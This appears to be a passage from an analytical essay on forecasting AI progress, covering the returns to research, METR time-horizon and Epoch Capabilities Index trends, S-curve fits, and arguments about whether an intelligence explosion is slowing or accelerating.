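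With an r of 0.7, progress would slow, but software would have to improve about 24-fold before the growth rate fell by a factor of 2.6. A long-run average could therefore badly mislead a developer or government planning for the first months of automation. In these examples, however, a young method raises the speed of progress, not r. Progress would accelerate in this first phase only if the returns to research on the new method were above 1 while it was young.

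The advantage could also be brief. Research by people and AI systems uses up the easy ideas, so a workforce that did research ten times as fast would get through two years' worth of them in about ten weeks.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

If reasoning training owed its early success mainly to easy gains, progress should have slowed by now. In May 2025, Epoch AI explained why progress might slow soon. Reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1, had used less than a hundredth as much compute as the largest training runs of any kind. If compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of those runs within about a year. It could then grow only as fast as total training compute, and progress might slow too.

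The forecast included two caveats: developers might run out of suitable problems sooner, and better data or algorithms might have caused most of the gains, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed. In August, Ho and Berg, also at Epoch AI, expected high returns to reasoning for at least another year because researchers had probably not yet found many of the easy improvements.

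The compute part of the May forecast apparently came true within about two months for at least one model, xAI's Grok 4, but the possible slowdown in progress did not follow. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It rose at the same pace between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

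Expectations of a sudden leap also proved wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it reasonably plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring time horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, but there had been no very large jumps.

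### An S-curve and what came after it

Ge and colleagues' study, published in February 2026, was the most explicit statistical case for a slowdown. They used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential curve to such data, but Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

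They also fitted a model with separate S-curves for reasoning and for everything else. The midpoint was November 2024 for models without reasoning, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and June 2026 for reasoning. The fitted model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential curve until early July 2026, then level off unless researchers make another breakthrough.

Later measurements contradict the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its midpoint, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after the midpoint, so the maximum can't have been much above four and a half hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in METR's measurements at the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus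 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound is above the curve's likely maximum.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that several curves fit the same history and imply very different futures. They did not present the curves as rigorous forecasts. METR gives a similar reason for rejecting an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of its maximum.

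The model with two S-curves is harder to judge, because its forecasts differ from METR's only for the second half of 2026. The first evidence from that period doesn't support it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete still doubles every 3.6 months. But the two-curve model is consistent with continued progress if researchers have made another breakthrough since, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has found a new method or improved an old one.

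Progress exceeded expectations, including Cotra's. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, or one working week.

Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The forecast period runs through 2027, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025.

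### How reliable the trends are

METR's revised measurements give a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, or growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and 131 days since 2023, or about 6.9-fold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months would be about tenfold a year.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from changes in measurement. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days before it added longer tasks and changed its testing software in January 2026, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The revision shortened the estimate to 131 days, which raised the measured growth rate by about a quarter. A chart by Dror Poleg with data to April 2026 shows METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, so the models added in early 2026 barely changed the trend.

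By May 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update includes much longer tasks, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the older series.

Uncertainty about how long people need for each task seems to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

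The two main measures also differ in how much they show progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year. In the same analysis, METR's horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. An estimate of how much reasoning training changed the pace therefore depends on the measure as well as the date chosen for the break.

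### Fast progress with growing inputs

These forecasts could have failed whether r is high or low. Under balanced growth, software improves at r times the growth rate of research input, so a steady trend can continue with an r of 0.5 or 2 as long as research input keeps growing. To infer r, an analyst has to know how fast research input grew over the same period.

In the example of a young method, with a true r of 1 and research input growing by 1.15 log points a year, software growth fell from 3 to 1.43 within a year. If research input had instead grown by 3 log points a year, or about 20-fold, software would have kept growing by 3. An analyst who still used 1.15 for research input would find an r of 2.6 every year and might conclude that the method's early success was real.

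Research input is unlikely to have grown 20-fold a year across a whole company, but it could have for a single new method, because developers can move staff and chips to it from older work. Compute for reinforcement learning grew even faster than 20-fold a year between o1 and o3. This kind of growth can't last once the new method already uses most of a company's resources.

Total resources have also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. AI systems also supply more of the labour. Patel notes that the top 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August.

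A decline in software progress would also be slow to show up in the capabilities index, because the index reflects training compute too. In the example with a true r of 1, software improves by 1.9 log points in the first year and 1.3 in the second. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it adds 1.4 to both, so the total falls by only 18%, from 3.3 to 2.7. For an index that rises by 15 points a year, an 18% slowdown is less than 3 points, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score extends about 3 points either side of its central value. The index's steady rise is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in progress, but not against the gradual decline that a young method would produce.

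The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI too, just to keep up the present pace. This need for growing inputs is central to his case against an explosion. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He wrote in September, before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic. That finding doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's inputs were growing too.

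METR (2026) explains in a July note that capability trends alone can't show how much progress came from AI's contribution to research. An analyst also has to estimate what the other inputs contributed. Without those estimates, the same results could come from a method with persistently high returns or from one whose returns are falling while companies spend more to compensate.
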